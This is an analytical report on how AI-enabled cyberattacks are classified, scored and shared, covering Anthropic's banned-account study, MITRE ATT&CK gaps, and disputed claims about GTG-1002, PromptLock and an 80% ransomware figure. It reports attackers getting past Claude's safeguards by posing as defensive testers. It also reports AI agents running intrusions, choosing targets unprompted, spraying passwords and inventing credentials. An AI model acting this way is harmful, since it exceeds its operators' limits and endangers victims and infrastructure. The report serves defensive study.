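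The taxonomy also doesn't yet handle AI agents or systems made up of several models. This limitation was modest in 2024 but has been serious since the Hugging Face intrusion, in which a combination of OpenAI's models did the hacking.

The paper considers several objections. The burden on reporters seems the most serious, since a small company might reasonably give up on a form with 30 fields. Bieringer and colleagues reply that much of the information could come from existing model cards, that reporters can leave fields blank, and that the list is an ideal from which others could select a minimum. They also admit that reproducing an attack may require the model itself, which conflicts with protecting the owner's intellectual property, and suggest that a trusted third party could act as an intermediary.

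*AI Security Priorities*, by contrast, recommends extending ATT&CK and STIX to cover threats to AI systems rather than building separate taxonomies. The two positions are largely compatible, because an extension to STIX could carry most of Bieringer and colleagues' fields. Extending the existing standards would also spare recipients another conversion between formats, which is probably more useful than having a purpose-built form.

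### NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new draft of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes defences and includes a glossary. It is meant to inform later standards and guides, and it doesn't set out a form for reporting incidents. Reporters could use the taxonomy to fill in the attack type on the form from Bieringer and colleagues, which accepts any established framework.

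NIST's series comes closer than their taxonomy to covering attackers' use of AI. The OECD's summary of the 2025 edition lists "misuse violations" among the attacks on generative AI, alongside prompt injection and supply chain attacks. Misuse means getting around the restrictions a model's owner has placed on its use. If an attacker tricks a model into writing malicious code it would normally refuse to write, the category covers the trick but not what the attacker then does with the code. The category also would not apply in the clinic example if the agent wrote the deceptive email without being tricked, which is quite possible because a request for such an email can look like a request for ordinary office correspondence.

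The draft also uses the term "SI systems" where earlier editions used "AI", the same change of vocabulary as in the FBI's alerts.

### What would make AI companies share with rivals

*AI Security Priorities* asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Better sharing of information and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. (Several of the authors work for companies that could profit from some of the agenda's recommendations, but their disclosure statement does not name information sharing as one of them.)

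The agenda's argument for sharing is that a few companies hold most of the critical knowledge and face the same threats, including foreign spies and theft of their models. When one of them discovers a new kind of attack, the others may not learn of it until it is used against them. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly, sometimes within months.

Anonymity would make companies less afraid of embarrassment, and the agenda recommends removing identifying details, combining reports and limiting who can see what. But anonymity is hard in such a small industry. If only five companies train models of a certain size, and one reports an attack on its training, the other four will have a good idea of which company it was. Strict rules on what recipients may do with a report would probably protect the sender better than removing its name.

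AI companies should find it easier to reciprocate than participants in Automated Indicator Sharing did, since the same attacker may try several providers. To discourage members from using others' reports without contributing their own, the agenda suggests membership fees, expected contributions and, where appropriate, making incident reporting a condition of receiving reports.

Antitrust law is a concern because the members compete, and a meeting about security could turn to products or release dates. The agenda proposes defining in advance which subjects members may discuss and excluding commercial matters. It also suggests liability protection for companies that report in good faith.

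The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already offers both kinds of protection for threat indicators and defensive measures, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. In March, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the Trump administration's approach to AI cyber risks relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the Act makes possible. The agenda also calls for companies to share near misses and failures of AI systems. Some of these involve no attacker, so it is doubtful whether the Act would cover them.

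On 12 November President Trump's AI task force considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. Neither discussion produced a rule or a new legal protection.

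### The sharing bodies that exist

| Body | Status | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating | Coordination among some of the leading AI companies |
| CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) | Operating, with an AI playbook since January 2025 | Voluntary reports of AI security incidents and vulnerabilities |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Launched in 2024 | Anonymised reports of attacks and accidents |
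| White House coordination group | Set up in July 2026 | Software vulnerabilities, including those that AI systems find |
| AI-ISAC | Planned, with no timetable as of February 2026 | Threat information about AI across industries |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Draft proposal since August 2026 | Confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is the closest AI developers have to their own information-sharing body. *AI Security Priorities* describes it as a partial solution, with gaps in who takes part, how deeply it deals with security and how systematically members exchange information.

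The government's arrangements are voluntary and have different purposes. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) asks partners to share information about AI incidents within the collaborative. They can also use CISA's general web form, but should then email a JCDC representative to alert them. The White House group brings AI developers together with essential services such as hospitals and banks. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a body for exchanging vulnerabilities and avoiding duplicated work, which is quite different from a provider reporting that a customer is attacking a clinic.

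An AI-ISAC would fit that case better. An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis centre, is a standing body through which organisations, usually in the same industry, exchange warnings. Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC in July 2025. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that officials were still circulating a draft plan and had no date for creating the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wanted to settle the design first so that companies wouldn't feel the need to set up a parallel group. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, had already argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It has an obvious interest in that outcome, but a clinic's security staff may well prefer to receive warnings about AI with all their other warnings.

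CISA's role has also become uncertain. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that President Trump's AI task force does not include the agency. Experts think that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators on AI security.

By August 2026, companies had begun to design a separate body, SAFE. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that Nvidia started, published a draft, to which Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, among others, contributed. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which collects reports to learn from them without assigning blame. SAFE would also take reports of near misses. Krell expects these to be its most valuable material, because nobody publishes an account of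 an agent that tested a boundary and failed to cross it.

SAFE's proposed duties are stricter than those of the voluntary schemes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. The duty to publish is in tension with the promise of confidentiality, because a company might report a near miss to a closed group but hesitate if it expected to have to publish an account a month later.

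OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance. If SAFE had been running in July 2026, Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion to it, but the exchange would have had no right to the OpenAI records that identified the models responsible.

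## Anthropic's mapping of 832 banned accounts: what ATT&amp;CK did not describe

An AI provider can read what attackers asked its models to do, information that is rarely in the incident reports on which ATT&CK is based. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that sorted a year of such records into ATT&CK's categories. Every observation fitted a category, but the attacker they rated most dangerous had a list of techniques much like those of dozens of others, because ATT&CK had no category for what made that attacker more dangerous.

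### From account records to technique numbers

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts for the same reason in that period, but the researchers used only those with enough detail to map. They produced a summary of each account's activity, picked out the techniques it described, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, which was then current. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. (Verizon's 2026 breach report used eleven months of this data.)

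An "observation" probably means that an account used a technique at least once. The average account has 16.7 observations and the median account used 16 techniques, so few observations are likely to be repeats. If each technique is counted only once per account, an account that asked for one malicious program counts the same as one that asked for fifty.

| What the account used Claude for | ATT&CK label | Share of accounts |
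|---|---|---|
| Building tools, mostly malicious programs | Develop Capabilities (T1587) | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | 64.7% |
| Gathering data from a computer | Data from Local System (T1005) | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | Impair Defenses (T1562) | about 55% |
| Hiding code inside a legitimate program | Process Injection (T1055) | 30.3% |
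| Spreading from one computer to others on a network | Lateral Movement (a tactic) | 6.5% |

Most account holders used Claude to prepare for an attack, and few used it to find their way around a network they had already entered. These figures may understate how often attackers reached the later stages, because Anthropic could have banned some accounts before their owners broke into anything, and other attackers may have done the later work by hand or with another company's model.

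From the first half of the year to the second, Account Discovery (finding which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and Automated Exfiltration by 6.2%, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and Phishing by 8.6%. The two techniques that rose are usually signs that an attacker already has access to the system.

### Why the risk score adds its parts

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. Threat is worth up to 35 points and reflects how clearly the user meant harm, how skilled they were, what threat intelligence shows about them, and how they tried to avoid detection. Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, here means how far the model could help with the requested harm. It includes points for the interface, and coding agents and direct programmatic access get the most because they can automate work. Impact is worth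 up to 30 and covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's investigators and its classifiers (programs that flag harmful use).

Traditional risk formulas estimate whether an attack will succeed. They multiply threat, vulnerability and impact because an attack needs all three, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to identify accounts that deserve attention even when one of these is missing or unclear. They give two examples that multiplication would score as zero. An inexperienced user might accidentally produce a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding agent. Another user might build malware on purpose, with no evidence yet that anyone has used it.

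The invented scores below show how much the choice matters. The last column is 100 times the product of the parts, with each part expressed as a fraction of its maximum.

| Account | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate malware, no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Accidental attack program | 0 | 28 | 24 | 52 | 0 |
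| Modest on every part | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6.4 |

The third account's product is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. It ranks last when the parts are added and first when they are multiplied. Adding seems clearly better for a provider deciding which accounts to investigate.

This makes the total score hard to interpret. The deliberate malware and the accident get almost the same score, though the first warrants a ban and the second mainly a better safeguard. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

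A low impact score can also mean either that there was little harm or that Anthropic couldn't see it. In the clinic example, the provider has only the drafts of one email, so it would have to score impact by guessing what the email might do. If the clinic then reported losing 40,000 patient records, the score should go up, even though the attacker had done nothing new. Publishing the three parts separately, with "unknown" as a possible value, would avoid some of this confusion.

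### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations. They also mention that a growing number of users, including some with little skill, asked for help with work inside a network.

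That may well be what happened, but better detection could produce the same rise, and the researchers accept that it may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at finding serious attackers, it would have banned more of them even if their number had stayed the same. Better detection could also give investigators more information about each account, and so more reasons to give it points.

The techniques support the trend only modestly. The most common ones changed little during the year, and the median account used 16 in both halves. The write-up also doesn't state the cutoff between low and medium risk. The average score was 46.8, and if the cutoff is close to that, a rise of a few points per account could move many accounts from low to medium.

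The researchers also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Other evidence supports this, including Miessler's count of published incidents, but a sample of accounts chosen for their detail can't show it.

### An ordinary list of techniques

One attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, got the maximum score of 100. It was behind the espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, well above the median of 16 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a comparable profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

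Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The number of techniques therefore accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared). Technical skill had a similar correlation, 0.28, with the rest of the score.

Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep working. The attacker connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to hacking tools. The agent ran the tools, read the results and decided what to try next, while people set the overall direction.

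Suppose one attacker asks a chatbot for 30 scripts over a month, each for a different technique, and runs them by hand. Another gives an AI agent the name of a target and leaves it to carry out the same 30 techniques overnight. Both attacks would map to the same list of ATT&CK techniques, even though a defender would have only a few hours to stop the second, compared with a month to notice the first.

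According to the study, ATT&CK had no identifier for an agent that runs a whole sequence of steps, changes course as it goes, or acts without a person. The researchers nevertheless report that all 13,873 observations fitted existing categories. They built the dataset by looking for techniques in the account summaries, so an agent's decision to move from one technique to another would not have been recorded as an observation.

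MITRE's entry for the GTG-1002 campaign has the same gap. It describes an agent working with minimal human involvement and, under Automated Collection, Claude Code gathering data "without human direction". These details are in free text, so someone who searches a database by technique number won't learn how independent the agent was.

The entry also shows how far two codings of one campaign can differ. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, where Anthropic counted 30. MITRE's list omits three that Guru and colleagues single out as typical of this attacker's hands-on work: remote login over SSH (T1021.004), Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) and Archive Collected Data (T1560). MITRE's summary mentions lateral movement, but none of the 26 listed techniques belongs to that tactic. The difference may be due to Anthropic having access to its internal records, while MITRE relied on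 what Anthropic had published. The lack of lateral movement techniques is unfortunate because lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account in Anthropic's study.

### Anthropic as source, coder and judge

Anthropic recorded the activity, chose the accounts, assigned the labels and designed the score, and each step could have affected the results. Probably no one else could have done the study, since no one else had the prompts.

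Anthropic chose accounts with plenty of detail, which probably excluded people who asked for one deceptive email and never came back. The attacker in the clinic example might not have qualified. The median of 16 techniques therefore describes busy accounts, and the median for everyone who misuses Claude could be much lower.

The study also covers only one company's models, so it leaves out attackers who use only open models. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, a programming tool, so writing malicious programs was naturally the most common use. A study of a general chatbot's banned users might find more fraud and fewer malicious programs.

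The researchers give no figure for how often a second analyst would choose the same technique labels. Their most common tactic label was also already out of date when the study came out. Defense Evasion appeared in 84.4% of accounts, but MITRE had split it in two five weeks earlier, in version 19 of ATT&CK.

Claude graded each user's technical skill, based on their prompts and use of tools. Guru and colleagues tested whether this mattered by removing the skill grade from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.96. This is a good check on the skill grade, but it doesn't test the judgements of intent and impact, which also came from Anthropic.

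The score gives extra points for using coding agents, yet accounts that used only the chat interface had much the same risk profiles as those that used only coding agents. Either the extra points make little difference, or the chat users scored higher on something else.

The study shows much more about what users sought from Claude than about what happened to their targets. The 54 accounts with lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, almost ten above the overall mean. But a request for help spreading through a network does not show that the attacker succeeded, or even that there was a network. Matching a sample of accounts to victims' logs would help, but it would require cooperation between providers and victims that hardly exists yet.

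These problems weaken the percentages and the trend more than they weaken the point about ATT&CK. One well-documented attack is enough to show that a list of techniques can leave out how independently an AI agent worked.

### New techniques for AI

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described how state-linked hacking groups were using OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* proposed categories for these uses, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance", "LLM-aided development", "LLM-supported social engineering" and "LLM-assisted vulnerability research". Each describes using a model to help with a familiar part of an attack. The categories fit the evidence at the time, since none of the 2024 incidents on Miessler's tracker went beyond such help.

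ATT&CK already had a code for obtaining AI tools when Anthropic did its study. Version 19, in April 2026, added a technique, T1682, for attackers who use a public AI service to research their targets. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) gives two examples of the technique. One is Kimsuky, a group that used LLMs to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts to target. That example comes from Microsoft's post, which was published more than two years before ATT&CK added the technique.

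The other main addition was Generate Content (T1683), with one sub-technique for written material and another for audio, images and video. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that it covers content attackers write themselves, buy from others or produce with AI. The clinic email would get this code whether the attacker wrote it by hand or used AI, so the code is useful for describing fraud but not for counting AI-enabled attacks.

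T1682 establishes that the attacker used AI, but few organisations will be able to apply it. MITRE notes that much of the behaviour happens where the target can't see it, and suggests looking for related stages instead, such as initial access. Evidence for T1682 itself would usually have to come from the AI provider.

Neither technique covers the most common use in Anthropic's study. MITRE excludes malicious code from Generate Content and directs analysts to label it Develop Capabilities, a label that 69% of the accounts already had. That label is the same whether a person or a model wrote the program.

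Version 20 followed in October. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) among its new techniques, both under the tactic Execution. In a direct injection, the attacker gives the AI system instructions openly instead of hiding them in something it will read. Both techniques are attacks on AI systems, which MITRE had previously covered mainly in ATLAS. The new labels therefore don't help to record an attacker's own use of AI.

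Guru and colleagues had asked for categories that apply across ATT&CK's tactics and describe agents that make decisions and chain techniques together. Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE when the study came out. MITRE's release notes for version 20 list the same kinds of entry as those for version 19, such as techniques, software, groups and campaigns, with no new kind for autonomy. MITRE could still describe particular agent behaviours as techniques.

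### The breach of Mexican government systems

The version 20 notes also announce a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The case is a good test of what ATT&CK can record, because the AI seems to have made an important decision without being asked.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican public bodies. Gambit Security uncovered the breach and published detailed findings in April 2026. VentureBeat reports that the stolen data included the records of 195 million taxpayers, and that Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved.

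One target was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial equipment, to help analyse that intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files and other traces. The attacker used commercial AI tools, mainly Claude, to explore the utility's office network and to write and refine a 17,000-line script.

Dragos reports that the AI, without any prompting about industrial equipment, noticed that the utility's control systems were within reach, rated them a valuable target and started working on a way in. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water industry's information-sharing centre, adds that the AI recommended password spraying (trying likely passwords against the system) and then carried it out, but the attempts failed.

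Dragos concludes that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and that the AI supplied that knowledge. The company also stresses that current models don't give attackers new capabilities against such systems, and the AI apparently did nothing a specialist couldn't have done. The case matters because an attacker with no interest in industrial equipment ended up attacking it.

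ATT&CK has labels for the search of the network and the password attempts, but those labels would be the same if an experienced person had picked the target instead of the AI. The AI's choice would have to go into the free text, as it did in the GTG-1002 entry.

Sources disagree even on the size of the breach. Dragos counts 11 government organisations plus the utility, while ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies*, a summary of Gambit's findings, counts nine. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records the attack on the utility as a separate event. Someone combining these sources could easily count one campaign twice.

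ThreatCluster also reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the attacker's remote commands. This figure is helpful, but it measures the AI's share of the commands, not its share of the decisions. A person might enter the few commands that determine the attack's outcome and leave hundreds of routine ones to an agent. An agent might also choose the target and suggest commands for a person to paste in.

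### A technique or a field for autonomy?

MITRE could add a technique called something like "autonomous orchestration". Software that already handles ATT&CK technique IDs could use it immediately, and analysts could search for every attack labeled with it. It might pass MITRE's usual test for a new entry, since an agent's speed could give defenders something different to detect.

But an agent that runs a whole attack is involved at every stage, so MITRE would have to list orchestration under every tactic or choose one arbitrarily. Techniques are also recorded only as present or absent, which doesn't capture how independently an agent acted. Creating an AI version of every existing technique would be even worse. Version 20 has 706 techniques and sub-techniques for corporate systems, so this would double the catalogue and give analysts twice as many chances to disagree.

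The alternative is to leave the techniques unchanged and record autonomy in a separate field. Miessler's tracker does this with one label per attack, which is quick to assign but hides differences in autonomy between steps. In the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, the agent explored networks on its own, while a person directed the final download of stolen data.

A field on each step would preserve this difference, especially if it recorded separately who proposed the step and who carried it out:

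| Step | ATT&CK label | Who proposed it | Who carried it out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: writing the email | Generate Content (T1683) | Attacker | AI agent | Provider's records |
| Clinic: logging in | Valid Accounts (T1078) | Unknown | Unknown | Clinic's login record |
| Water utility: trying passwords | Password Spraying (T1110.003) | AI | AI | Files recovered from the attack |
| GTG-1002: downloading the stolen data | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Attacker | AI agent | Anthropic's account |

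Analysts would often need to enter "unknown", as for the clinic's login. If they entered "attacker" whenever they saw no sign of AI, the field would make attacks look less autonomous simply because victims hold less evidence than providers.

A third question, whether a person approved the step, would be valuable but harder to answer. At the water utility, the AI both recommended and ran the password attempts, and it is unclear whether the attacker agreed to them first. Someone would also have to test whether different analysts give the same answers, because "who proposed it" is ambiguous when an attacker says "get me into this network" and the agent chooses one of five ways to do it.

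The field is still the better way to record autonomy, because it can be attached to any technique, old or new. New techniques make sense where AI gives attackers a distinct method, as with prompt injection. The field belongs mainly in records of particular attacks, since the same technique can be autonomous in one attack and manual in another. MITRE could start with its campaign entries, which already describe how the attacker used each technique. Other organisations could record the same details in a STIX extension if they all used the same one.

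A yes-or-no label would also lose its value as agents become common. Guru and colleagues expected scaffolding to distinguish the most dangerous attackers from the rest. By the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising organisations on handling "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. With such tools available, attackers no longer need to build the scaffolding themselves. If most intruders let an agent choose and run the steps, defenders will learn little about which ones to worry about from the label "autonomous" alone.

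## Disputes over how much of an attack was done by AI

A report's autonomy field is useful only if someone has the evidence to fill it in. In 2025, three widely reported claims about AI's part in attacks drew strong criticism. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. The security company ESET said it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a university prototype. A working paper linked to MIT's Sloan business school attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to groups that use AI, but the school later withdrew the paper.

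### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. It estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort.

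The operators entered a target into a framework they had built, which split the attack into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code. They got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms running defensive tests. The copies mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. At certain points a person reviewed the results and decided whether to exploit a weakness, use the stolen passwords or keep the data. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

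Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak the framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. The accounts also fed Claude far more data than it returned as text, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read. These patterns are good evidence that software was operating the model, but they don't show what percentage of the work the AI did, and Anthropic did not publish its calculation.

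It is also unclear what the percentage measures. The full report applies it to "tactical work", while the post applies it to "the campaign", which is a bigger claim. The full report gives two examples. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. In these examples, people did about 3% to 5% of the work if it is measured by time, but all of it if it is measured by decisions to go ahead with an attack.

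None of these measures includes building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part of the system and said it took intensive human work, according to *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* (CyberScoop). Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. If AI's share of the attack is measured by counting requests, a request that produced an invented password still counts as work done.

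Anthropic corrected the post a day after publishing it. The original gave the speed as "thousands of requests per second", which was wrong by a factor of at least hundreds. Speed was one of the main grounds for the 80% to 90% estimate. Anthropic added a dated note explaining the change, which was good practice, but anyone who had already copied the figure would have missed it.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained no indicators and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack noted that the report named none of the hacking tools. It also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave the company credit for disclosing the campaign, but pointed out that outsiders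 still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the output was.

Easterly's objection is the most relevant to how much of the attack the AI did. Indicators such as internet addresses would have helped a company check whether GTG-1002 had attacked it, but they can't show whether Claude or a person was making the decisions. To show this, Anthropic could have published counts of actions at each stage, the number of times a person rejected Claude's advice, and a sample of the logs with sensitive details removed. LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motives, and the estimate of the AI's role could be right regardless of them.

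SC Media also questioned the results, saying that a handful of successes among 30 targets, or about 10% to 17%, could mean that the targets had good defences or that the AI-driven approach had serious limits. It added that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group as Chinese, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

A month earlier, the security company Volexity had concluded with high confidence that another hacking group, UTA0388, was using LLMs. According to The Stack, Volexity published indicators and acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove LLM use. It based its conclusion on the combination of the attackers' nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of their campaigns. Volexity didn't have the attackers' prompts, and it claimed only that the group used LLMs to assist its operations, without estimating how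 much of the work the LLMs did.

Klein replied to some of the criticism in his interview with CyberScoop. He said Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others it had sharing agreements with, but did not want to make them public. He also said a person had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude could test them. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude, but said "you still need a human operator". As evidence of China's involvement, he cited overlaps with earlier state-sponsored groups and said the operators kept office hours and took weekends off.

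Some accounts of the attack dropped these qualifications. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that Anthropic claimed at least 30 organisations had been breached, although 30 was the number of targets. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in its full title. Three weeks later, subcommittee chairman Josh Brecheen said at a U.S. House hearing that the attack showed complex campaigns could run with "little to no human interaction".

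Most of the later detail comes from Anthropic itself. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues reported that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They gave the group their highest risk score even though it used an ordinary number of techniques. MITRE relied on Anthropic's account but identifies the attacker more cautiously, as a "likely China nexus" group.

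The attacks of 2026 make it much more plausible that agents can do most of the hands-on work in an intrusion. But they don't confirm the figure for this campaign, and nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate it from what the company has published.

### PromptLock

Anthropic had evidence of an attack but published no traces that outsiders could examine. Outsiders could examine the PromptLock program, but no one had used it in an attack.

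In late August 2025, ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware among files uploaded to VirusTotal. The program contained fixed prompts, which it sent to an open model from OpenAI. The model wrote short scripts, which the program ran to search a computer's files, copy selected data and encrypt it. ESET published the fingerprints of seven samples so other companies could look for the files and check ESET's description.

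ESET had seen no attacks using PromptLock and did not say that criminals had used it. It thought the program was either a proof of concept or unfinished. Its press release of 27 August also called PromptLock a "proof of concept", but added that the threat was "very real". The headline claim that PromptLock was a first was much easier to remember than the qualification that it was a proof of concept.

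The program's makers then came forward. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, and his colleagues had built it for a study called "Ransomware 3.0" to show that an LLM could carry out a complete ransomware attack. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work, and that it did not function outside the laboratory.

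iTnews also reports that ESET had taken the files for working ransomware made by malicious actors. That goes further than ESET's own announcement, which left their origin open. Still, ESET could not have settled the matter by studying the code more closely. A program that encrypts files looks the same whether a criminal or a doctoral student wrote it.

On 3 September, ESET added a note about the NYU study to its post, saying that the news supported its view of PromptLock as a proof of concept and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The second claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a kind of program, but many readers would take "first known case" to mean that someone had used it against a victim. A clearer heading would have been "prototype, origin unknown".

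The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, records that PromptLock had caused no actual harm but could credibly lead to some. By the definitions used here, PromptLock was neither an AI-enabled attack nor a near miss, because nobody tried to attack anyone with it. However, SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* points out that criminals were already using AI in attacks that encrypted victims' files or extorted money from them.

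### The 80% ransomware figure

ESET had at least examined a program that called an AI model. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) made a claim about thousands of attacks without showing that AI was involved in each one. Two researchers from MIT Sloan's cybersecurity group wrote it with two employees of Safe Security, a security company. They reported that AI-enabled groups were responsible for 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks (80.83%), but the paper's subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

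The paper labelled whole groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups, including 815 by LockBit alone. If one member of a gang had asked a chatbot to improve a ransom note, all of the gang's attacks that year would have counted.

The total of 2,811 has a separate problem. The paper presents it as all the recorded attacks, but it equals the 2024 attacks of just ten groups, which the paper lists in another table:

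| Groups | Attacks in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Eight groups counted as AI-enabled | 2,272 |
| Play | 340 |
| Medusa | 199 |
| Total | 2,811 |

The 80.83% figure is eight large groups' share of the attacks by ten groups. It leaves out every other ransomware gang, so it can't be the share of all ransomware attacks that used AI, even if the eight groups had used AI every time. The paper also excludes Play and Medusa from its AI-enabled count but includes them in a table of the top ten "AI-associated" groups. If that table were right, the same method would give 100%.

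The evidence for the labels was thin. For four of the eight groups, which made up three quarters of the AI-enabled count, the reference in the main table is a general CISA overview of the group. Techzine reports that specialists could not tell how the researchers had determined that AI was involved. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, self-spreading malicious programs from 2017, as AI-powered attacks that needed minimal human intervention. But worms have spread by themselves for decades and need only ordinary automation to do so.

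The figure spread widely before anyone prominent challenged it. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks and that the statistic was based on "comprehensive, real-world data". The figure originally described groups rather than individual attacks, although the subtitle of the paper it came from had already applied it to attacks.

Beaumont and another security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, then publicly criticized the paper, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* recounts. Beaumont argued, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that companies that respond to incidents still trace them to familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. He added that generative AI ransomware was "not a thing".

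This was a strong reason to distrust the 80% figure, but it didn't show that the true figure was near zero. An intruder can log in with a stolen password and still use AI to write the ransom note or search the files, and most responders would have no way of knowing.

MIT Sloan removed the working paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine. MIT Sloan was right to withdraw the paper. With different labels, the data could have supported a narrower claim about how many attacks came from groups with some documented use of AI, provided that the paper included the evidence for each group.

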